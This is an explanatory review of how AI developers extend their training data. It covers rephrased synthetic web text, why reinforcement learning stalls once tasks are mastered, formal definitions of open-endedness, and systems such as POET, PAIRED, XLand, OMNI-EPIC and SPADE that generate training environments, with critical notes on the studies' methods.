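Several features of the study limit how far its results apply to leading models. The web text was unfiltered, so some of the saving probably comes from cleaning that a good filter would also do. With a fixed amount of data, synthetic text gave larger models a smaller advantage. All the synthetic text was only one step removed from human writing, so the results can't show what happens over several generations.

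*BeyondWeb* (2025) reports similar savings at a slightly larger scale, though it comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation and so has an interest in the result. Its mixture is 40 percent rephrased text and 60 percent web text from RedPajama, a public collection. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture needed 23 billion tokens to match the average score that RedPajama alone gave after 180 billion, a factor of 7.7. Compared with Nvidia's synthetic data in the same proportions, the factor was 2.7. The 7.7 figure overstates the benefit of rephrasing, because DatologyAI rephrased pages it had already selected for quality, while RedPajama is only lightly filtered.

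One of the company's smaller experiments is a fairer comparison because both models learn from the same source text. A billion-parameter model trained on two passes over 10 billion tokens of good web text averaged 45.5 percent on 14 tests. Replacing the second pass with a rephrased version of the text raised the average to 49.2 percent. In a related experiment, training on 20 billion tokens of fresh web text gave 46.2 percent, so on these tests rephrasing helped more than doubling the amount of real text.

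Part of that advantage may come from format. DatologyAI estimates that less than 2.7 percent of web text is conversational, while the tests consist of questions. A model trained on many questions and answers will do better on these tests even without any additional knowledge. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring loss on ordinary text, and they still found large savings.

The rewriting model may also add knowledge of its own. Llama models were trained on trillions of tokens, and a student trained on 20 billion could pick up some of that knowledge through the rewritten pages. Li and colleagues would then class the rewriting model as an outside signal. A leading developer would gain less, because it has no model trained on more text than its own to learn from. The evidence that small rewriters do nearly as well as large ones suggests that added knowledge isn't the main reason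 rewriting helps. *RePro* (2025) improved billion-parameter models with a rewriter of the same size, and the gains remained when the comparison model used the same total computation for four passes over the best web text. But no published study has run the cleanest test, which would use a rewriter trained on less text than its student.

### Learning a small library

Rephrasing has diminishing returns when the source is small, because later paraphrases of a page mostly repeat earlier ones. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, addressed this problem using 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in total. In their method, EntiGraph, GPT-4 lists the people, places and ideas in a document, then takes them two or three at a time and writes about how they are related in that document. An article with 20 such items has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so a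 short source can produce a lot of varied text. EntiGraph generated 455 million tokens, 350 times the size of the source.

Llama 3 8B was trained further on EntiGraph's text, mixed with ordinary web text so that it wouldn't forget what it knew. It then answered 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the books without access to them, and its score rose from 39.5 to 56.2 percent. Letting the original model look up passages in the books gave 60.4 percent, so the training achieved 80 percent of the improvement that lookup did. Training on the books themselves made the model slightly worse. Training on paraphrases helped less than training on the same amount of EntiGraph's text, and the gap widened as the amount grew.

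At least some of the gain must have come from the books, because GPT-4 scored only 51.3 percent without access to them, less than Llama 3 8B scored after training. GPT-4 is a much stronger model than Llama 3 8B, so some of the gain might also have come from GPT-4's own knowledge of the books.

Yang and colleagues explain the gain by saying that the synthetic text "rearranges" what the books already contain. If one chapter connects A to B and another connects B to C, a model trained on the chapters may learn both connections and miss the one from A to C. EntiGraph writes that one out. In their mathematical model of the process, the share of connections that the trained model knows after t synthetic passages is roughly

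$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\Big(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\Big)$$

p is the share stated outright in the source, and C is the most that can be added by following chains of stated connections. Each a<sub>k</sub> is the chance that a new passage supplies a connection of type k, and μ(k) is the proportion of that type. Easy connections appear before obscure ones, so the curve rises more and more slowly and levels off at p + C. The measured scores fit this shape but were still rising at 455 million tokens, so the plateau is a prediction.

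The formula also shows how these gains are consistent with the data processing inequality. The books limit what a model can learn about their contents, but a model that reads them once or twice learns far less than that limit allows. Writing out the connections uses computation to bring the model closer to the limit.

### What this adds to the supply

Developers already use rephrasing widely. *BeyondWeb* lists Kimi K2, Qwen 2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose makers report substantial use of rephrasing or gains from it. If 30 to 40 percent of a training set is rephrased text, the set is 1.4 to 1.7 times as large as its human part. With datasets growing 2.7-fold a year, that would delay the forecast date when human text runs out by only roughly four to six months.

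If the mixture needs 5 to 10 times fewer tokens, the delay would be 19 to 28 months. That is probably too optimistic for a leading developer, because the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens already assumes filtering and repeated passes, which would give part of the same benefit. The savings were also measured on models with at most 8 billion parameters.

Rephrasing mainly relieves a shortage of high-quality text and does much less to fill gaps in what the data covers. A model can write a clear explanation of a finished spreadsheet, but it would have to invent most of an account of how the analyst built it, including the mistakes. Running the formulas would at least show whether the invented steps produce the right numbers.

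## Why does learning stop in a fixed environment, and what would an open-ended one add?

A model learns nothing more from the meetings exercise once every attempt passes, and its learning slows well before that.

### What eight attempts can teach

The common algorithms compare each attempt's reward with the average reward for a group of attempts at the same task. Let the reward be 1 if an attempt passes every test and 0 otherwise. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

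Suppose a model tries the meetings exercise eight times and three attempts pass. The average reward is 0.375, so the advantage is 0.625 for each pass and −0.375 for each failure. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the parameters don't change.

If the model succeeds with probability p, its reward has variance p(1 − p), which is zero at both extremes and peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. In the simplest case, this variance is also the strength of the training signal. Say the model only has to choose between sorting by start time, which passes, and sorting by length, which fails, and one parameter sets the log-odds of the right choice. Raising that parameter changes the log-probability of the right choice at a rate of 1 − p and that of the wrong choice at a rate of −p. Multiplying each rate by its advantage and averaging gives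 the expected update:

$$p\,(1-p)(1-p) + (1-p)(-p)(-p) = p(1-p)$$

This measures advantage against the true success rate. Measuring it against the average of eight attempts instead makes the update seven eighths as large. Some algorithms also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives a flatter curve that peaks and reaches zero at the same points.

| Success rate | p(1 − p) | Chance that eight attempts include both passes and failures |
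|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 8% |
| 2% | 0.02 | 15% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 57% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% |
| 70% | 0.21 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 57% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 8% |

A developer can use harder tasks by running more attempts at each one. At a 2 percent success rate, 64 attempts include at least one pass 73 percent of the time, which fits the lower limit of 2 or 3 percent that people in the industry gave Barber and Denain. Their suggested upper limit of 70 percent is more surprising, because the signal at that rate is still 84 percent of its peak. Presumably they expect the model to learn more from a harder task with the same amount of computation.

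Learning slows gradually near mastery. In the one-parameter example, halving the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent takes about nine times as much training as halving it from 10 percent to 5 percent.

### Opponents that improve

Learning stops in the same way in some games. In noughts and crosses, a player can avoid ever losing by following a short list of rules. Two players who follow these rules draw every game, so the reward never varies and neither player can learn anything more.

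Go provides a learning signal for much longer because a program can train against itself. The opponent improves whenever the program does, so the program's success rate stays near one half, where the signal is strongest. AlphaZero learned this way. But self-play keeps working only while there are better strategies to find. In rock paper scissors, two players who choose at random also win equally often, even though neither can improve.

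Self-play also can't teach a program skills outside its game. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, points out that no amount of self-play in Go or virtual football will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry, because the opponents change while the rest of the environment stays fixed.

### A definition of open-endedness

Hughes and colleagues formally define a process that doesn't run out. A system produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂ and so on, which could be environments, proofs or saved copies of an agent in training. An observer studies the first t artifacts and builds a model to predict later ones. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how badly that model predicts artifact T.

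The system is novel if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words, whenever the observer stops studying, and whichever later artifact it looks at, a still less predictable one comes afterwards. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

so that studying more of the earlier artifacts always makes a later one easier to predict. An open-ended system is both novel and learnable.

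Suppose a student works through a series of programming exercises and tries to predict the solution to each one before seeing it. With invented losses, the start of an open-ended series might look like this:

| Exercises studied | Loss on exercise 2 | Loss on exercise 3 | Loss on exercise 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 1 and 2 | | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 1 to 3 | | | 1.2 |

Losses rise along each row, which is novelty, and fall down each column, which is learnability.

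Random noise shows why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. Television static never repeats a frame, but once the observer learns that every dot is random, later frames are no harder to predict than the present one. Static therefore isn't novel in the formal sense. If the television keeps switching to new and arbitrary kinds of noise, each channel may surprise the observer, but the old channels don't help predict the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable. A task's success rate p doesn't show whether the task is learnable. Guessing coin tosses succeeds half the time, which maximizes p(1 − p), but practice never improves that rate.

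Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs new but couldn't learn from them, an engineering student would find them new and learnable, and an alien who already knew everything about flight would find nothing new. The observer's choice of loss also determines which features count, and to prevent cheating, the observer has to make that choice without knowing anything about the system.

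Whether a system is open-ended also depends on how long the observer watches. Someone who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles may find them open-ended for years, but eventually starts to forget the earlier ones. An article on the chain rule is harder for a reader who no longer remembers what a derivative is. Hughes and colleagues therefore call a system finitely open-ended if it meets both conditions up to some time limit, and infinitely open-ended if it meets them indefinitely. Nobody can confirm by watching that a system is infinitely open-ended, because that would require seeing all its future artifacts.

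Under this definition, losses of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2, would count as endless novelty even though the increases become negligible. The learnability requirement is stricter, and fails if a single extra artifact doesn't help.

For training, the model is the most important observer because it has to learn from the artifacts. Hughes and colleagues prioritize human observers, since the aim is to produce things that people value. A generator could satisfy the definition with the model as the observer and still produce nothing that people care about.

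By this definition, a language model trained on a fixed dataset isn't open-ended for anyone who can model that dataset. AlphaGo, a Go program that came before AlphaZero, is open-ended for human players. It kept finding strategies that surprised experts, who could improve by studying its games, but all its discoveries were about Go.

### Environment generation as a goal

Clune's paper made generating environments an explicit goal for the whole field. He proposed AI-generating algorithms, which would learn to produce general AI with as little human design as possible. They would have to learn three things that researchers mostly design by hand: the structure of the network, the learning algorithm, and the environments to train in. He considered environments the least studied of these and probably the hardest.

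Clune's main argument is historical. Researchers spent decades writing programs by hand to detect edges and textures in images, and from about 2012 networks that learned their own features did better. He expects the same to happen in the rest of machine learning. He also points to evolution, a simple process that produced human intelligence without aiming at it. Evolution used an enormous amount of computation, and he concedes that his approach might need far more computation than researchers have.

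Clune doubts that a generator could produce intelligence by selecting for it directly. Selecting bacteria by IQ score would achieve nothing, because they would all score zero until something about as clever as a child had evolved. Inventions also tend to come from unexpected directions. The microwave oven, for example, came from radar research, not from attempts to heat food faster. He therefore favours a search that keeps many different problems and solutions, in the hope that some will lead to something better.

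### POET

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), with Clune as one of the senior authors, had made a first attempt a few months earlier in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. POET trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross obstacle courses and generates new courses as it goes. A few numbers describe each course: the height of stumps and steps, the width of gaps, the number of steps and the roughness of the ground. A small neural network controls each walker, which earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved when the walker finishes with at least 230 points.

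POET starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, then repeats four operations.

1. **Mutation.** It picks courses on which the walker scores at least 200 and makes up to 512 altered copies, for instance with slightly wider gaps.
2. **Difficulty test.** It tries existing walkers on the new courses and discards those that look too hard (a score below 50) or too easy (above 300). It gives priority to the most unusual of the rest, and each new course gets a copy of the walker that does best on it. POET keeps about 20 courses active and retires the oldest to make room.
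3. **Practice.** Each walker trains on its own course. POET tests 512 slightly altered versions of its network and moves the parameters toward the versions that did better.
4. **Transfer.** From time to time, POET tries the walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident walker, a copy of the visitor takes its place.

In one run, transfer between courses produced a better walker. A walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along on bent knees, which worked well enough there. POET made a copy of the course with small stumps, where the walker kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied the upright walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the crouching walker after the same amount of training.

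About half of the transfer rounds in the three main runs replaced the resident walker with a better one. When Wang and colleagues turned transfer off, POET solved no courses in their hardest category.

The researchers also tested whether other methods could solve the courses that POET had generated. When they trained new walkers directly on three of these courses, the best scores were 18, 40 and 14, because the walkers learned to stop in front of obstacles to avoid falling. They then trained walkers starting on flat ground and raised the difficulty step by step toward the target course, using as much computation as POET had used to get there. These walkers often solved the easier courses but fell well short on the harder ones.

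The comparison favours POET, because the targets were courses that POET had already solved. The experiment supports the claim that an indirect search can find skills that direct training misses. But a developer usually wants a particular skill, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance.

### Regret as a measure of difficulty

Wang and colleagues chose POET's limits of 50 and 300 by hand for this walker. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Dennis, Jaques and colleagues objected to such thresholds and to the computation POET uses on courses it then discards. They wanted a generator that would adjust difficulty by itself.

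The test case was an agent that has to find a goal on a grid with obstacles. Placing the obstacles at random almost never produces anything like a maze. Rewarding the generator whenever the agent fails is no better, because the generator learns to wall off the goal.

Their method, PAIRED, trains a second agent, the antagonist, alongside the main one, the protagonist. The generator's reward is the difference between their scores, an estimate of the protagonist's regret:

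$$\text{regret} = U(\text{antagonist}) - U(\text{protagonist})$$

The generator scores zero when the goal is unreachable, since both agents fail, and when both agents solve the maze equally well. To score higher, it has to find mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't yet.

Regret also favours the easiest of these mazes when faster solutions score higher. Suppose the antagonist scores 0.9 on a short maze and 0.6 on a long one, and the protagonist fails both. The short maze gives the generator a higher reward, so the protagonist faces it first. Once the protagonist can solve it, the regret disappears and the generator has to build something harder.

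Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on mazes designed by people.

| Training environments | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random obstacles | 0% | 0% |
| Generator rewarded for failure | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

PAIRED was clearly the best of the three, though its agents still failed most of the time. Dennis and colleagues prove that if the training settles with each side playing its best response, the protagonist's policy minimises its worst-case regret, but they note that training several agents against each other doesn't always settle.

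PAIRED's estimate of regret has two weaknesses. It gives the same regret to an impossible maze as to one whose solution neither agent can find, so the generator can't lead the protagonist beyond what the antagonist can do. It also subtracts the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score over several attempts, so luck can inflate it. If the task is to guess a coin toss and each agent gets four attempts, the antagonist's best score averages 0.94 and the protagonist's average is 0.5. The generator would earn 0.44 for a task that has nothing to teach. The grid mazes leave little room for such tasks, but a generator with more freedom might find them.

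A later method, prioritised level replay, draws tasks at random instead of training a generator. It estimates the agent's regret on each task and keeps an archive of those with the highest estimates. The agent trains only on tasks from the archive. A new task replaces the archived task with the lowest estimate if its own estimate is higher, so tasks drop out as the agent masters them.

### Billions of tasks in XLand

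DeepMind tried this kind of selection on a much larger space of tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D world with ramps, floors and coloured objects. Each task combines a landscape, a set of other players and a goal for every player. Goals are logical combinations of simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the other, who tries to stay out of sight.

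Training on a fixed mix of tasks didn't produce a generally capable agent. Stooke and colleagues therefore kept changing the mix to suit the agent's current level, and trained several generations of agents, each of which started by imitating the one before. The final agent earned some reward on every test task that a person could solve, though this is a low bar, since satisfying the goal for a moment is enough. It also did well at capture the flag, which wasn't among the 700,000 games it had trained on.

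In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team added rules that the agent has to discover. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might disappear when they touch and leave a purple cube behind. The agent, AdA, gets several tries at each task and remembers the earlier ones, so it can experiment first and use the results later.

AdA's scores improved with more tries on over 80 percent of a thousand new tasks. On 30 tasks designed by people, it improved about as quickly as human players. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the rate of improvement is a fairer comparison than final scores.

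Agents trained on randomly drawn tasks did much worse than agents trained on selected ones, and prioritised level replay was the best selection method tested. Increasing the pool from 200 million to 25 billion tasks also raised scores, especially for the larger of two models. These results support the idea that a bigger supply of well-chosen tasks produces more general skill, at least within one simulator.

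### The limits of a fixed space

All of these systems search a space that their designers fixed in advance. POET's courses have a maximum gap width and stump height, and Wang and colleagues say the system can eventually "max out" the difficulty. Its successor, *Enhanced POET* (2020), aimed for an unbounded supply of challenges and used small pattern-drawing networks to shape the ground. But *LLM-POET* (Aki, Ikeda and colleagues, 2024) reports that difficulty still tends to level off under both versions.

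XLand allows more than 10<sup>40</sup> tasks, but that number is a poor measure of their variety. One of the tasks that people could solve and AdA couldn't required using one object as a tool to move another, which hardly ever happens in XLand. In Forethought's terms, XLand has plenty of quantity but a gap in coverage. Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA's new abilities begin to level off after about a month of training. They think going much further would require both a richer environment and a larger agent.

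To let the generator produce anything at all, Clune proposed using neural networks, which can in principle represent any environment that a computer can run. In an early test, one such network learned to produce images for training a second network to recognise handwritten digits. A person would not recognise the images, but the second network learned from them four times faster than from real digits. However, this generator had a fixed target, accuracy on real digits, which an open-ended search lacks. Clune warns that the space of all environments may be too large to search.

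### Which new tasks are worth having?

A generator with that much freedom needs a measure of which environments are worth keeping, and none of the measures above is enough. A difficulty test, a regret score and a novelty bonus would all accept a version of the meetings exercise that merges meetings only if they start at a prime number of minutes past the hour. The model might fail it at first and then learn it, and a generator could produce such variants forever. This problem is less visible in narrow simulators, because their designers have already decided that walking or navigating a maze is worth learning.

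Clune writes that he doesn't know what the generator's reward should be. His most promising suggestion is to reward an environment if agents from earlier environments learn it faster than new agents do, and if they still have something to learn there. The first condition favours environments that share structure with the others, much as different places on Earth share the laws of physics. Checking this condition takes a lot of compute, since it requires training a new agent from scratch for comparison. The condition also wouldn't rule out the prime-number exercise, because a model that had mastered ordinary merging would learn it quickly.

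Clune leaves open how to keep the environments relevant to people, but suggests giving the generator internet access so that it could base tasks on textbooks, videos and existing tests. Hughes and colleagues see language models as a more direct solution, because a model trained on human writing has learned something about what people find interesting. Such a model can also write an environment as a program, so the generator is not limited to a fixed list of gap widths and stump heights. LLM-POET and OMNI-EPIC both use language models as the generator.

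## How do language models write new training environments?

A training environment on a computer is a program, and language models can write programs. The proposal is to have a model write a simulated world and the code that scores an agent's actions in it. The agent trains there, and its results help guide what the model writes next. A language like Python can express anything a computer can simulate, so the tasks could range from kicking a ball to waiting tables.

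A generator with this much freedom could also produce worthless variants forever, such as an exercise that merges meetings only at prime-numbered minutes. Researchers had tried to define interestingness with formulas, but these failed once a system optimised for them. *OMNI* (2023) introduced the idea of asking a language model which tasks are interesting.

### OMNI-EPIC step by step

*OMNI-EPIC*, by Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, with Clune as a senior author, combines this judgement with environments written as code. The learner is a simulated R2D2 robot that can move forward or backward, turn, jump or stay still. The system works in a loop.

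1. An archive holds the tasks that robots have learned and the tasks they have failed. It starts with three written descriptions.
2. The system picks an archived task at random and retrieves the ones most similar to it, both successes and failures. A language model reads them and describes a new task that should be interesting and within reach.
3. A language model turns the description into Python code. Separate functions set up the world, update it after each action, give the reward and decide when an attempt ends. If the code doesn't run, the model sees the error message and tries again, up to five times.
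4. A further model call compares the new task with its nearest neighbours in the archive and discards it if it adds nothing interesting. This catches repeats of tasks that the generator didn't see in step 2.
5. A robot trains on the task by reinforcement learning, starting from the policy for the most similar task that a robot has completed.
6. A separate function, which the model wrote along with the environment, checks whether the robot succeeded.
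7. A learned task goes into the archive. After a failure, the model revises the environment, perhaps by simplifying the world or changing the reward, and the robot tries again. If it keeps failing, the task goes into the archive as a failure.

The reward helps the robot learn, and the separate success check determines whether it completed the task. For the task "run forward", the reward might encourage speed and a regular running motion, while the success check only measures whether the robot got far enough. Since the robot never trains on the success check, it has less opportunity to exploit mistakes in it.

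In one run, the robot could already cross a bridge with gaps, one of the three starting tasks, and then learned to cross a bridge with moving segments. The generator combined the two into a bridge with gaps and moving segments, and the robot learned to cross that too, starting from its policy for the moving segments. Failures also affected later tasks. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, the generator left pushing out of later platform tasks. When the robot couldn't get through a set of obstacles, the next task had fewer. In total, robots learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the interestingness check rejected one.

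Faldor and colleagues tested the design by removing first the archive and then the model's judgements of interestingness. Both changes reduced the variety of tasks, which they measured by placing each task's text and code on a map and counting the occupied squares. They report a significant difference (p < 0.05), but each version had only three runs, and the exact form of their test can't produce a p-value below 0.05 with so few.

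Both changes also reduced the number of new tasks that were interesting, suitably difficult and eventually solved. A language model decided what counted as interesting, so this measure favours a system that already uses a similar judgement to filter its tasks. With the full system, the count kept rising for as long as the team had the resources to train, but the run described above covered only about two dozen tasks. In a longer run of 200 rounds, the team assumed that robots would solve every task, so that run shows only that the generator can keep proposing new ones.

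The team published the code for one task from the longer run, and the code doesn't match the task's description. The robot is supposed to clear 15 pieces of debris from a building site and put each in the right bin, carrying one at a time. It also has to avoid a bulldozer driving in a rectangle and an excavator swinging through half a circle. In the code, the bulldozer weaves along a curve and the excavator is a ball that moves in a full circle. The bins are solid boxes, and a piece counts as placed as soon as it touches the right one, so a robot could succeed without learning to put anything in a bin. The code also doesn't stop the robot from pushing several pieces at once.

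Each robot in these experiments learned its own tasks, and Faldor and colleagues offer no evidence that the skills carry over to others. They also restricted the generator to one physics simulator, though they would like it to install or write other simulators.

### Three other early systems

*EnvGen* (Zala, Cho and colleagues, 2024) gave the language model a much smaller job. GPT-4 chose settings such as the terrain and the player's starting equipment for Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements. A small network trained in these versions and in the original game. GPT-4 was then given the network's success rate on each achievement and adjusted the settings to work on its weaknesses. A whole run needed only four calls to GPT-4. The network scored 32.2 percent, compared with 26.4 percent after the same amount of training in the original game alone and 50.5 percent for human players.

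In *AGENTGEN*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had a model write 592 planning environments with 20 tasks each. The model wrote them in a formal language that states what each action requires and what it changes, so an ordinary planning program could find the solutions. The researchers collected 7,246 good solutions and trained Llama 3.1 models to imitate them. On four planning tests in the same formal language, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 3.0 to 33.3. The low starting score suggests that the model could barely use the format, so part of the gain probably came from learning it. On household chores, grid worlds and text adventures written in other languages, the success rate rose by 10.0 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.7 percent for the 70-billion-parameter model (presumably percentage points in both cases).

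Aki and colleagues used a language model inside POET, the system that develops obstacle courses and walking robots together. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on hand-drawn courses with captions, so that it could draw a new course from a phrase like "environment with many holes". To compare it with Enhanced POET, they trained new robots directly on every course each system produced, five times per course. They measured what robots gained from moving between courses by how much each system's own robot beat the best of the five. This gain averaged 1.11 ± 0.42 with the language model and 0.83 ± 0.42 with Enhanced POET, which they report as a 34.4 percent improvement. They acknowledge that the uncertainty is high but don't explain what the ±0.42 measures. If it is the standard error of each average, the difference could easily be chance.

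### Puzzles that become harder

In most of the work from 2025 and 2026, the learner is itself a language model. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 puzzle environments for such models by hand in *RLVE*, so the project tests whether more environments help, not whether a model can write them.

One of the environments generates a random list of numbers for the model to sort without running code, and a sorting program checks the answer. The difficulty level sets the length of the list. Training starts with the easiest lists, and whenever the model gets at least 90 percent right at the current top level, the environment adds a harder level. Other environments use Sudoku, integrals and routes through networks.

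Zeng and colleagues started with ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small reasoning model that had stopped improving on its original 136,000 training problems. Training on the puzzles for about 1,100 GPU hours raised its average on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 points. Continuing to train on the original problems for 3,600 hours raised it by 0.49 points. Any new set of problems might have helped a model that had stopped improving. In a second comparison, which started from a model with no previous reinforcement learning in reasoning, training on the puzzles still gave a score about two points higher than training on 103,000 mathematics problems.

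They also trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the environments and tested them on 50 others. Each increase in the number of environments improved the results, even though a single environment can generate unlimited problems. In Forethought's terms, the models benefited from greater coverage, which extra quantity alone couldn't provide.

### Environments written during training

In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a single language model both writes environments and learns to solve them during training. For each environment, it reads a passage from a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science documents, along with earlier environments that it found hard, and then writes a game in Python. Many of the games hide information that the player has to discover over several turns. Training uses a new set of 24 games every four steps, so a full run of 400 steps uses up to 2,400 games.

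The main experiment used a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and eight tests that weren't part of the training. Four consist of Reasoning Gym puzzles, which are fairly similar to the games. The other four cover competition mathematics, science and programming. The following scores are averages for each group.

| Training | Mathematics, science and code | Puzzles | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
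| None beyond the starting model | 62.2 | 38.3 | 50.2 |
| Fixed set of games by the same model | 62.4 | 40.4 | 51.4 |
| 400 puzzles from Zeng and colleagues | 59.8 | 46.3 | 53.0 |
| Fixed set of games by GPT-5.5 | 62.4 | 43.6 | 53.0 |
| Full system | 65.1 | 51.5 | 58.3 |
| Without the documents | 63.3 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| Without earlier games as examples | 63.1 | 43.4 | 53.2 |
| Without earlier games or training of the designer | 59.5 | 21.5 | 40.5 |

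The full system gained 13.2 points on the puzzles but only 2.9 on the other tests. The fixed sets of games hardly changed scores in mathematics, science and code, and the hand-written puzzles lowered the average. Training on generated tasks therefore helps most with similar tasks, and the gains on other tasks are less certain. For the full system and its variants, Liu and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best average on these same tests, which inflates the scores, though they say the gains persist late in training.

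They also had models write tool-use environments. Each has a simulated database, tools for changing it, and three to five user requests. After each request, code checks whether the database is in the right state. The 30-billion-parameter model improved by 13.9 points on ACEBench-Agent, 5.7 on the multi-turn part of BFCL and 3.6 on τ²-bench, which all test how well a model uses tools. The largest gain was on the test whose tasks most resemble the generated ones. The designer saw no test questions, but its instructions described the same general kind of task.

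Liu and colleagues compare these results with AgentScaler, an earlier system of the same size that built its environments from thousands of real software interfaces. AgentScaler scored higher on τ²-bench (61.8 to 52.6) and lower on ACEBench-Agent (60.0 to 75.9). The two teams used different data and evaluation procedures, so the comparison doesn't establish which kind of environment is better.

### What developers use

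Developers already train language models on generated environments, but most of their methods start from something people made. *DeepSeek-V3.2*, a 2025 technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes three large groups of tasks.

| Kind of agent | Tasks | Environment | Source of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | Real | Generated by models |
| Coding | 24,667 | Real | Taken from existing projects |
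| General | 4,417 | 1,827 generated environments | Generated by models |

For the coding tasks, DeepSeek collected problem reports from GitHub and the changes that fixed them, and an agent set up each project so that the code would run. For the general tasks, an agent built an environment and a set of tools, then wrote a task, a solution and a function to verify the answer. It made the task harder over several rounds, updating the solution and the verifier each time. These fully generated tasks are only about 6 percent of the three groups combined.

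Reports from 2026 describe a similar mixture. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) starts from public software tools, GitHub projects and industrial data. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) adds cases where the model had failed DeepSeek's own employees. *Micius-Flash* (2026), which describes a model for engineering, converts expert-reviewed work scenarios from the semiconductor industry into environments, then uses the same method for game development.

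The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes other ways to generate tasks from software. Scale-SWE uses separate agents to build the environment, write the tests and describe the problem. In CLI-Gym, agents break working command-line systems to produce realistic errors. This is a clever way to create difficult repair tasks, because breaking a system is usually easier than fixing it and the original shows what a fix should restore.

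Research tasks are harder to verify because a good report has no single correct form. Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a fully automatic system for producing research tasks, with a different environment for each stage of training. *QUEST* (2026) generates each task along with a tree of grading criteria, and reports that its largest model had the best overall results on eight benchmarks among recent open-weight research agents. That ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the tasks, because the agents also differ in their starting models and training methods. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) has models replicate published papers, so every new paper that a model could replicate adds a possible task. The models are rewarded according to automatically written criteria.

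### Rebuilding existing software

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (June 2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil proposed another way to use existing software, which they call replication training. The model receives a detailed specification of a program and has to write one that behaves identically, with the original program as the reference. They suggest starting with small encryption tools before moving on to websites, professional software and games.

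The proposal deals with part of the verification problem. A developer who wants a copy of a calendar program can run any list of meetings through the original to get the correct output. The output also shows how the original handles arbitrary choices, such as whether back-to-back meetings merge, so nobody has to guess them or write them down again.

Barnett and colleagues estimate how much of this work a large training run would need. DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. A person spending five minutes on each would need about six years of continuous work to solve them. The model's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A run with a thousand times as much computation and the same number of attempts per task would need tasks worth about 6,000 years of human work. Barnett and colleagues give 10,000 years as the right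 order of magnitude, but acknowledge that the figure depends on how many attempts and repetitions future training uses.

The essay reports no experiments. It acknowledges that thorough tests still take a lot of engineering, that programmers rarely need an exact copy of existing software, and that the method probably won't teach management or planning outside programming. No finite set of tests can show that two complex programs always behave identically, so a model could pass with a copy that fails on untested inputs.

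All three work at Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the economy by developing simulated workplaces and training data. SemiAnalysis' *rl environments and rl for science* lists it among the companies that build environments for AI developers. Mechanize therefore has a commercial interest in persuading developers that they need many more environments, and the essay ends with a job advertisement.

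Less than three weeks later, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argued in *Sweatshop data is over* that specialist expertise had become the bottleneck, and that good environments need specialists' full-time attention. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* adds that existing environments are rudimentary, with a limited choice of tools and little support for working in groups. Replication training might reduce the need for experts where suitable software exists. It does less for jobs like legal work, where Mechanize says a simple scoring script can't judge the result.

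### Faulty tasks and verifiers

The building-site task shows that generated code can run without errors and still test the wrong thing. Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to judge whether robots had completed their tasks, and the generated success checks matched their judgments 72.7 percent of the time. The team had also tried using models to judge images of the robot, but found they weren't accurate enough.

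Zeng and colleagues first tried having leading models write puzzle environments, then decided to write them by hand. The models had trouble writing unambiguous instructions, generating valid and varied problems, and building verifiers that could handle every kind of answer. This was in 2025, and models have since become much better at programming.

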